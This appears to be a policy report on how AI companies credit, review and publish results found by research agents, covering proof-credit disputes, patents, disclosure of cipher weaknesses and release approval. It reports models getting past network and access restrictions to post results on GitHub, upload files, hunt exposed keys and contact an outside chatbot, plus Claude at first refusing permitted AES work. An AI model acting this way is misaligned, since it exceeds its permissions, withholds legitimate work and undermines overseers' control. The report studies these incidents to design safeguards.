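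The neutral person should also take over the discussion of credit. Bubeck led the team that had produced the proof and was negotiating with the people whose credit it affected. He says Alpöge's refusal to join the meetings made him feel he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Buckmaster called the collaboration purely personal, while Bubeck says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models. A mathematician acceptable to both sides could have asked about this in writing and proposed an order of release. Neither side would have to accept the proposal, but a company that rejected it would have to explain why.

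Literature searches are the easiest of these controls to carry out and apply to every result. After OpenAI's August release, Stephen Miller complained that its sphere-packing result relied on a paper he had published in 2016, and that the company was "running roughshod over the work of others". Anyone can check a complaint like this by comparing the two papers, whereas answering Buckmaster's question about his drafts requires logs. The search should look for sources of the method as well as earlier proofs of the theorem. A specialist should then check it, because a model may be unable to identify the source of an idea it absorbed in training.

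A company that gives its model 4,000 problems cannot negotiate with everyone who works on them. It could do a literature search for every result and take the other steps only when staff had heard of a competitor's progress or the work used a customer's data. By OpenAI's own account, its staff had already heard of a competitor's progress when work on Navier–Stokes began.

Companies also have a commercial reason to adopt these controls. As of October, Buckmaster still used Anthropic's tools but kept ideas he considered original out of AI systems. Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if a rumor can lead to thousands of agents working on them. That would slow research even if no company misused a draft.

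### Crediting the AI system truthfully

OpenAI's August statement on attribution avoids a false claim of human authorship, but it covers only how to divide credit between the company and its model. A reader told that "our system" generated an argument may not realize that the argument's main idea came from a paper published ten years earlier.

Statements about human input can mislead too. Bubeck told Alpöge in a message that the model had proved the Navier–Stokes result "with very little human input". He also says that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. That may be true, but staff still contributed to the proof by choosing the problem, deciding when to move agents onto it and passing ideas between groups.

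A short contribution statement could make this clear. For Navier–Stokes it might read: "OpenAI staff chose the problem after hearing a rumor and directed the agents' effort. The agents found the argument, building on published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean formalization." The company would also name the accountable owner and list the checks people had made. If an outside mathematician rewrote the proof, the company would credit the rewriting separately.

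Companies should also not be able to trade credit. In the same message to Alpöge, Bubeck offered the pair all the academic recognition for a proof they had not produced. He may have meant this generously, since their work had prompted OpenAI's effort. But a paper that credited them with discovering the proof would have been as misleading as one that ignored their work on Euler.

On 26 October OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries. It can still use the results to promote its models. Engadget reports that the outside groups explaining the new computer science and physics results receive credit for what they write, and must ensure that the researchers and ideas the models drew on are acknowledged. These groups know the literature, but they can't trace an idea to an unpublished draft unless OpenAI also gives them its logs and training records.

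### Human inventors in patent law

The European Patent Office, like the American and British courts, accepts only human inventors. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions. Under the new guidance, an AI system is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and a person must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A scientist who uses Claude to test her own enzyme design can meet this standard, but one who asks an agent for any useful enzyme and receives a finished design may not.

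Germany's Federal Court of Justice also requires a human inventor, but in 2024 it allowed Stephen Thaler to name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted his AI system, DABUS, to create the invention. Readers learn more about the AI's role from that wording than from a person's name alone.

These rules can give a company conflicting incentives. Its publicity staff may want to say that the model worked alone, while its patent lawyers need a person who conceived the invention. If the company says both about the same invention, at least one statement is likely to be false, and a competitor could use the press release to challenge the patent. The publicity staff and the lawyers should work from the same provenance record.

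Outside researchers may also have a claim to be named as inventors. Under US law, anyone who contributed significantly to the conception of an invention is a joint inventor, even if they work for another institution. Supplying data is usually not enough, but suggesting the feature that makes an enzyme useful could be. A company that receives unpublished findings through its own product should therefore find out what the researchers contributed before it publishes or files a patent application.

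## Dangerous findings and publication without permission

Publishing a correct and fairly credited result can still do harm. If an agent finds a real weakness in the cipher that banks use, an accurate paper helps thieves more than a mistaken one would. Checking papers for errors doesn't prevent this harm, and it doesn't stop an agent from posting its work online before anyone at the company has approved it.

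### What Claude found in two ciphers

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a limited release, to develop two attacks on cryptographic algorithms. One attack is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Experts had reviewed it for two years, but Claude took only about 60 hours to find an attack that halves its effective key size. The attack reduces the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, but larger versions remain impractical to break.

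The other attack is on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data private. This version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but still far too demanding for anyone to carry out. Neither finding affected a system in use.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, four to eight weeks before publication. It asked academics to confirm the findings and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It announced the findings on NIST's public mailing list when it released the papers, which include working code for the HAWK attack. Waiting longer would have achieved little, because NIST holds its cryptography competitions so that people can find weaknesses before anyone relies on the winners.

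A flaw in a cipher that people already use would be much harder to handle. Anthropic raises this possibility but proposes no procedure, and says academia, government and industry all need to help decide how to respond.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Security researchers have long dealt with dangerous findings through coordinated disclosure. The finder confirms the flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainer, and the two agree on a publication date. The maintainer reproduces the problem, writes a fix, checks whether other products share the flaw, and then releases the fix with a short warning. The finder publishes the technical details once most users have had time to install the fix.

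Without a deadline, a supplier could delay a fix indefinitely. Google's security team Project Zero gives suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw. If a supplier fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details. Since 2025 the team has also named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without saying what the flaw is.

Agents make the confirmation step more important. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack, which Claude found in a week, took two researchers nearly a month to verify. A company that skips this work passes it to maintainers, who are often volunteers. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying for reports of flaws, after being flooded with worthless AI-generated ones.

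Genuine reports can overwhelm maintainers too. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic's model found "thousands" of severe flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software within about a month, and 99% still needed fixing when Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Anthropic had not said how many of the flaws it had validated. A 90-day deadline makes little sense for a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports at once, so a company should send the most serious reports first and help pay for the fixes.

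### Findings that nobody can patch quickly

A programmer can often fix a software flaw quickly, but a weak cryptographic algorithm has to be replaced by everyone who uses it. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for making digital fingerprints, was weaker than its designers had intended. Another team demonstrated a practical attack in 2017, and NIST wants the last users to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030. If the 2005 researchers had waited to publish until everyone had switched, far fewer people would have known they needed to. When an algorithm is in use, a company should therefore publish a warning early and the working attack much later.

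Biological findings are more dangerous to publish than software flaws, because often no fix exists. A vaccine or antitoxin can take years to develop, and health services then have to deliver it to people one at a time. In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin appeared to work against it. Two years later, federal researchers reported that an existing antitoxin did neutralize it. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what Barash and Arnon knew, but it also meant fewer people could test whether existing antitoxins worked.

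| Finding | Who should hear first | Can anyone fix it? | When details could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in a proposed or deliberately weakened cipher | Its designers | Yes, before anyone relies on it | After a few weeks |
| Flaw in software that people use | The maintainer | Usually, with an update | After most users have installed the update |
| Weakness in a cipher that people use | The standards body and the main suppliers | Yes, but replacement takes years | An early warning, with the working attack much later |
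| Method that makes a germ or toxin more dangerous | Biosecurity specialists and health authorities | Often not | Possibly never, beyond a general warning |

A company may never be able to publish a dangerous biological method safely, so it should consider the risk before an agent starts work. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that funders and institutions could require tests, access limits and audit logs, comparable to biosafety rules, for any agent that can use biological design tools.

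### Prompts, reasoning and the bare announcement

AGMAI recommends publishing results promptly, along with the prompts and a summary of the reasoning behind each result. Anthropic released its AES prompts, which the programmer Willison (2026) called the best part of the article. Anthropic mostly used them to tell Claude to stop looking for easy results and find something worth publishing. They contain almost no cryptography, so they would give an attacker little technical help. Anthropic also released the model's reasoning, which contains the key idea. For a cipher in use, publishing that reasoning would be as dangerous as publishing the paper.

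Even an announcement without details can help an attacker. Claude at first refused to work on AES, claiming that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and the researcher had to push it to try. If a company announced that it had broken a particular cipher, anyone with a similar model would know that the search was worth paying for. Each of Anthropic's two results cost about $100,000 in model use, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford.

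A company can keep a full record without publishing it immediately. It could seal the paper, prompts and reasoning in an archive and publish only a digital fingerprint of the files. If even the fingerprint would attract attention, the company could deposit it with a trusted outsider instead.

### The value of delay and the risk of secrecy

Delaying publication protects people because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they read about it, while defenders need time to write and install a fix. But delay works only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined about 200 secret software flaws and estimated that outsiders rediscovered 5.7% of them within a year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day delay is about 1.4%. If capable agents raised the rate to 10% a month, the chance would be about 27%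 over three months and 72% over a year. Nobody knows the current rate, but it has probably risen, which favors short delays and faster fixes.

Secrecy can also serve the people who keep the secret. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before Microsoft learned of it. After the agency lost control of its attack code, others used it in 2017 to spread WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals. A government that receives advance copies of an attack can therefore use them to protect the public or to spy on people. An AI company's industry partners who get the findings early gain an advantage over competitors who have to wait.

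A company may also use security as an excuse to hide its own mistakes. In September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged not disclosing the episode. Security would have been a weak reason to delay disclosure, because attackers would have learned little from a general account.

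The people who made a discovery shouldn't decide alone when to publish it, because they want the credit, and neither should managers with a launch date to meet. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of model tests months before the Hugging Face attack, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously.

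A company's security lead should be able to impose a security hold immediately. Within days, a small group that includes an outside specialist and someone from the body that can fix the problem should set a date for publication or another review. Biology has a precedent for outside advice. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods from papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice the following March, after the researchers revised the papers, but voted only 12 to 6 for publishing one of them in full. Experts with the same information can disagree, so the group should record its reasons and any dissent.

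The group also needs a rule about what it may withhold. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms from OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Under a similar rule for dangerous findings, a company could withhold the steps of an attack, but once users had a fix, it could not withhold the fact that its own product had been vulnerable.

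### The result that appeared on GitHub

Coordinated disclosure depends on people choosing when to publish. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model, the same one that had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, had posted a result publicly against instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff were testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit through GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, and to do so it got past restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up.

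OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating. The method evidently worked, so a review for correctness would not have stopped the post. The harm here was small. If the model had posted a way to break a cipher in use, attackers could have copied it before OpenAI closed the page, and private warnings would have come too late.

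OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to keep track of instructions during long runs and made the model's sessions easier for staff to inspect. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem acceptable on its own. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed actions to be minor. It then restored limited access.

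After an alert, the user can dismiss it as a false alarm and let the work continue. This is convenient for ordinary tasks, but someone else should approve anything that leaves the company, because the user who started the run may be the person most eager to publish the result.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports more cases that OpenAI described on 16 September, along with a new process for staff to report problems. In some of these cases, models uploaded data, an image and a workbook to public hosting sites without permission, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The agents were using the sites to complete their tasks or share files with each other, not to announce a discovery. A company's publication rules still have to cover such uploads, because an unpublished result can leak through a temporary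 file as easily as through a paper.

### Separating writing from publishing

A company should let agents write drafts and code in an internal workspace, but allow only people to publish. An instruction such as "post only to Slack" isn't enough to enforce this, because an agent may find a conflicting instruction elsewhere. Better training doesn't guarantee it either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet.

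The agent would place a finished draft in a queue, and the people responsible for its approval level would approve one exact version. A separate release service would then compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version and post the file only if the two matched. Only designated staff could operate the service, and the agent would have no access to its passwords or keys.

A company has to limit which outside addresses an agent's computer can reach, as well as keep its own credentials from the agent. Asianet Newsable describes one OpenAI model that searched public code for other people's exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts.

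OpenAI has moved in this direction. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. But IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once employees start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to the internet, Slack and code repositories. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring, which checks for sensitive information going to unauthorized destinations, among other things. Employees may well use models for publishable research at that stage, so a separate release service would still be useful.

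The company should also log everything that leaves an agent's workspace, recording where it went, when, and who approved it. The agent should not be able to edit this log. The log should include searches and questions to outside services, because a specific enough question can reveal an unpublished result. In a laboratory, outgoing material also includes DNA orders and instructions to remotely operated equipment. Deleting a file can't undo these, so a person should approve them before they go out.

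### When something gets out

A takedown plan should name the people who can stop an agent at any hour, ask a website to remove material, and preserve a copy as evidence. The company should rehearse the plan because a stop can fail. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen.

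IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control works even if a research project has no off switch of its own. It would have removed most of the September delay, but only if somebody had realized that the automatic stop had failed and given the instruction.

Stopping the agent doesn't remove the copies that other people have made, so the company also has to notify those affected. If the agent has exposed a flaw, the company should first tell the maintainer and the main users privately, with enough detail for them to protect themselves. It should also tell anyone who has built on a leaked result whether they may keep using it. It should then make a public statement that doesn't direct readers to copies still online.

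The law sets only some of these deadlines. According to Fortune (2026), no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents such as the one on the German wiki. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when.

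Under its September process, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. More complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, can take longer. These periods may suit public reports, but if an agent had just exposed a bank's cipher, the bank would need to be told the same day.

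## Who inside and outside the company can refuse publication

A release queue or a security hold works only if the people who run it can refuse a manager who wants to publish. This is difficult in an AI company; the same company chooses the problem, selects and checks the results, writes the announcement, and gains customers, recruits and investors from the publicity. The conflict of interest affects honest people too, because a researcher who has hoped for months that a proof is right will read it less skeptically than a stranger would.

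The conflict can also lead a company to publish too little, because managers who would rush out a breakthrough have a reason to hold back research that makes the company's products look unsafe. A company therefore needs people who can block a paper when its results are doubtful, and its rules should prevent them from blocking one because it would embarrass the company.

Outsiders often can't tell who can refuse publication. Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis five days after he asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) interprets his note as suggesting that he waited until the company had launched its shares. In extracts quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he took sole responsibility for not waiting longer and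 denied that he had timed the news for financial reasons. Anthropic had already sold its shares by then, so the news could not have raised the price it received for them, though it could still have benefited employees who held shares. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone there could have refused publication.

### Who could hold a veto

| Who | What they know | Whom they answer to | What they could stop |
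|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | The run, the failed attempts and the weak points | A research manager | Their own submission, but not a manager who publishes without them |
| Research-integrity officer | The rules on misconduct, credit and data, but seldom the subject | The board or the chief lawyer, if the company wants independence | A paper with an unresolved complaint about plagiarism, invented data or misused data |
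| Release committee | The reviewers' reports and the draft announcement | Usually the chief executive | Any result that needs its approval |
| Board committee | Mostly what managers report to it | Shareholders, or a nonprofit parent | A whole class of releases, or a decision by the chief executive |
| Outside reviewer | The field, and whatever the company shows them | Their profession, and the company if it pays them | Nothing, unless a contract gives them a veto |

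The project lead knows the most about the research but depends on a manager for promotion and computing time. A lead should be able to refuse to put their name on a result, and the release committee should see that refusal.

Universities that take US public-health funding must have procedures for investigating research misconduct. A company that pays for its own research doesn't have to, but it can still appoint an integrity officer. This officer shouldn't report to the head of research, who may be responsible for a disputed paper. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, an integrity officer could have delayed OpenAI's announcement for a few days while an outsider inspected the logs.

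Members of a release committee are in a weak position if the chief executive can replace them at will. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that the chief executive can overrule the committee only in writing, with a copy to the board.

In 2025 OpenAI committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its board's safety and security committee could halt a model's release. That commitment doesn't cover research papers. A board committee meets too rarely to read papers, but it could hear appeals and review a list of refusals and overrulings every three months.

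Outside reviewers know the field best, but the company usually chooses them. Suppose a weak paper has a 30% chance of satisfying any one reviewer. If the company quietly asks five, the chance that at least one approves is 83%. The company should therefore record everyone it asked, including those who objected.

Each veto should cover only what its holder can judge. The integrity officer, for example, could stop a paper over stolen data but not over an inelegant proof. If all five people could refuse a paper for any reason, and each independently refused 5% of sound results, the company would block 23% of them.

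### AGMAI's independence and its limits

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is the best-documented attempt to give outsiders a say in how an AI company publishes research. OpenAI approached some of the eventual members about setting up an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they agreed with OpenAI to create an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The headlines of Rai's *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (2026) and WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) wrongly credit OpenAI with forming the group.

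A company can dissolve its own board. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and disbanded it about a week later, after employees protested against one of its members. OpenAI, by contrast, could stop consulting AGMAI but could not close it. It also does not choose the group's members, according to *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.com.

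Hairer, one of the nine, adds that OpenAI had not contacted all of them and that nobody else takes part in their conversations. The Institute for Advanced Study provides technical, legal and communications support. Members work unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whose advice they seek. Hairer does not describe those requirements, but a duty of confidentiality could prevent a member who sees a result early from explaining why the announcement exaggerates it, if doing so would reveal unpublished details.

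OpenAI asks the group to help judge the significance of new results and to advise on how to release them and on academic standards. Rai reports that the company does not ask for advice on how fast to advance its internal mathematical research, while iXBT.com describes the excluded topic as how OpenAI develops its internal mathematical models. Either way, members are free to give unsolicited advice on the subject.

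AGMAI used that freedom in September, when its recommendations began by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by a proprietary model. AHM, which rejected the whole release, accused OpenAI of overlooking the central premise of AGMAI's position, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. In OpenAI's defense, much of the work already existed. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, reported that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems. AGMAI's request to stop could have affected only later runs, and AGMAI also wanted companies to release significant results once they had them.

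AGMAI has no power over such runs. It says that it makes no decisions at any company and that each company remains responsible for what it does. Hairer expected that companies might ignore the advice or use it for publicity. In a comment on his post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advising them was useful, since they could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they cared about academic standards. In favor of joining, Hairer argued that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain about the results.

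A group without a veto has to rely on public statements, and AGMAI said little in October. Peter Woit's *Slopocalypse* (2026), on the Columbia mathematics blog, quotes a statement in which the group left it to "the mathematical community to assess" how well OpenAI had followed its recommendations. Woit finds this baffling because the members were in the best position to judge. He goes too far in claiming that OpenAI ignored the recommendations completely, since the company formalized many results and disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. But his complaint about AGMAI is persuasive. Although nine volunteers couldn't check 722 manuscripts, and OpenAI could have used a good grade in advertising, the group could still have taken a few minutes to confirm and report that OpenAI had neither named the model nor published the prompts.

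AGMAI does not seem to have published any further recommendations by early December, though it may have advised companies privately.

Advisers can also resign. In 2022 Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, announced plans for a drone carrying one, although most of its AI ethics board had voted against a trial. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The threat of resignation works only if the company cares about losing its advisers, and each group can carry it out only once.

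Advisers with other ties to a company may be reluctant to resign or criticize it. According to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, the Yale mathematician Sam Raskin claims that some leaders of mathematical institutions receive money from Anthropic or OpenAI without necessarily disclosing it. He names nobody and is repeating what he has heard, so his claim is weak evidence of how common such payments are, but it is still a good reason to require outside reviewers to declare all their income from AI companies, including money for unrelated work.

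Other mathematicians can refuse to publish or reward a company's work, but they can't keep its proof or press release off the internet. news.at's *Mathematik und KI* summarizes an essay by the number theorist Frank Calegari, who points out that mathematicians control appointments, journals and teaching. A journal can reject a company's paper, and the Clay Mathematics Institute can withhold its prize.

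### When review becomes suppression

A company can use review to protect its image, as Google did before research agents existed. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review of "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before working on subjects such as sentiment analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems.

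In the same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper appeared in 2021 with Emily Bender of the University of Washington as its first author. Google had no authority over Bender, so it could not easily have suppressed the paper.

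Competition, like concern about image, can lead a company to withhold research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made publication harder and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some of the researchers said the company was reluctant to publish work that compared its Gemini models unfavorably with others. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year. Delaying a paper to protect a trade secret is a normal business decision, but holding back an unfavorable comparison is harder to defend, particularly if the company publishes the favorable ones.

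A similar dispute arose at OpenAI. Wired reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had become more guarded about research on AI's possible economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that the company should build solutions as well as publish on difficult subjects. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without seeing the studies OpenAI chose not to publish.

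Selective publication can badly distort the evidence that doctors rely on. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with those published in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, while 22 were not published. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

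Companies can also use contracts to suppress research. In the 1990s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, stopped Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing a study by invoking a contract clause that required its written consent. She had found that cheaper drugs worked equally well, and the paper appeared about two years late. Her case is more relevant to laboratory science than to mathematics, because repeating a suppressed trial takes patients, money and years, while a mathematician elsewhere can prove a suppressed theorem again.

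Research agents make suppression easier because an agent's unwelcome finding may sit in a log that only one employee has read, whereas Gebru and Cunningham could leave and tell people what had happened. A company should therefore record all of its agents' completed findings, including those that staff don't propose to publish. It should allow refusal only on listed grounds, such as an error, a security risk, a breach of someone's rights or a trade secret, and each refusal should have a written reason and an end date. Damage to the company's reputation should not be on the list. If the company also published the number of refusals on each ground every year, outsiders could at least notice if it began citing trade secrets for nearly all of them.

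### Contracts with outside evaluators

The companies that publish AI-generated research are also negotiating over what outsiders may publish about them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should not edit the main findings of evaluators who work inside them, and OpenAI soon took a similar position. Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported on 13 October that both companies had nevertheless sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October (summarized in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

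The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and banning anyone from working at two laboratories at once. One of the two sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said that with new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports but usually removes secret details, and that evaluators are allowed to say when it has made large cuts.

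A right to sign off on a report is a veto, even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who expects a refusal may leave out a criticism. A right to remove listed secrets is narrower but can still take out a great deal, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research handles this better because it forbids removals that merely hide bad news. The same terms would suit a mathematician or biochemist a company hires to review a research result.

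An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants another contract. Stan reports that Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and Anthropic pays the firm. A company could weaken this incentive by paying for several years in advance or by letting an independent institution choose the evaluator.

### What the law requires in December 2026

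The law rarely tells a company who must approve a research paper. It mainly punishes false claims afterwards.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that nobody can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, and that companies seem to want to excuse people from responsibility for scientific work. But a company can still be legally responsible for what its AI system says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that publishes an agent's false claim is likely to be held responsible too, whether or not anyone there understood the claim.

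US securities law applies most directly to announcements. It prohibits false statements, made in connection with buying or selling shares, about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors who sue must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This rule covers Anthropic, whose shares trade on Nasdaq. It also covers private share sales, so it applied to OpenAI before any stock-market listing. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing to list.

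A claim that a model can do a scientist's work alone might matter to investors, though an obscure lemma is unlikely to. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors by suggesting that its drive-through ordering system removed the need for people to take orders, when people had to step in for most of them. An AI company that hides how much its staff helped a research agent would make a similar mistake.

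In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and over whether and how to communicate it, so an approval record could become evidence of who made a statement. In 2024 the court decided that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule, but a misleading half-truth can. A company may therefore be able to say nothing about its failed runs, but it takes a risk if it cites a success rate without mentioning them.

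US rules also restrict what a company says publicly while it sells shares for the first time. These rules may explain the "constraint" that Alpöge mentioned, but in the published extracts he doesn't say what it was.

Courts give scientific papers more protection than they give advertisements. In 2013 a federal appeals court refused to treat a journal article's conclusions as false advertising, because scientists legitimately disagreed about the subject and nobody claimed the data were fabricated. A press release about the article would get less protection, so companies have a legal as well as a scientific reason to review press releases separately from papers.

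The new AI laws deal mostly with the safety of models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models, and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow the framework. The act does not require independent audits, and it has no rule about whether a theorem is true. Its rule on redactions would work well for research, though. A developer that redacts a safety document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

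The EU's AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, along with their output. However, since August 2026 it has required companies to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. This rule might cover a news item about a drug discovery, but probably not a proof about abelian varieties. Companies can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, which gives them a modest legal reason to name an accountable owner.

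| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Research publications | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | In force | Covers claims that mislead investors about something important | Covers what the company claims about them |
| US consumer protection law | In force | Covers research used in advertising | Covers what the company claims about them |
| California's frontier AI act | In force | Covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the safety framework | Requires risk assessment and reports to the state |
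| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Concerns safety documents and incidents, not scientific results | Follows California's approach closely |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Requires labels on some AI-generated text | Largely exempts research and testing before a market release |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No reported provision | Asks for internal controls and outside auditors |

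Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. A company could give the auditor and the committee authority over research releases, but none of the accord's reported terms require this.

US law limits a company's power to withhold the results of many drug trials. Sponsors must post the results of these trials in a public registry, usually within a year of completing them, whether or not the drug worked. No such duty applies to mathematical results, or to most laboratory research that an agent does before anyone tests a product on people.

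### What the companies disclose about their own procedures

OpenAI has said more than its competitors about how it releases mathematical results. It has described its consultation with AGMAI, its rules for revising the October manuscripts, and its experiment with letting outside groups explain or release results. It does not appear to have said who inside the company approves a result, whether that person can refuse the head of research, or what happens when reviewers disagree.

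Anthropic has described its terms for outside evaluators but does not seem to have published a procedure for approving research papers. It also has not explained whether Alpöge's announcement on his own website was an exception or something any employee could do.

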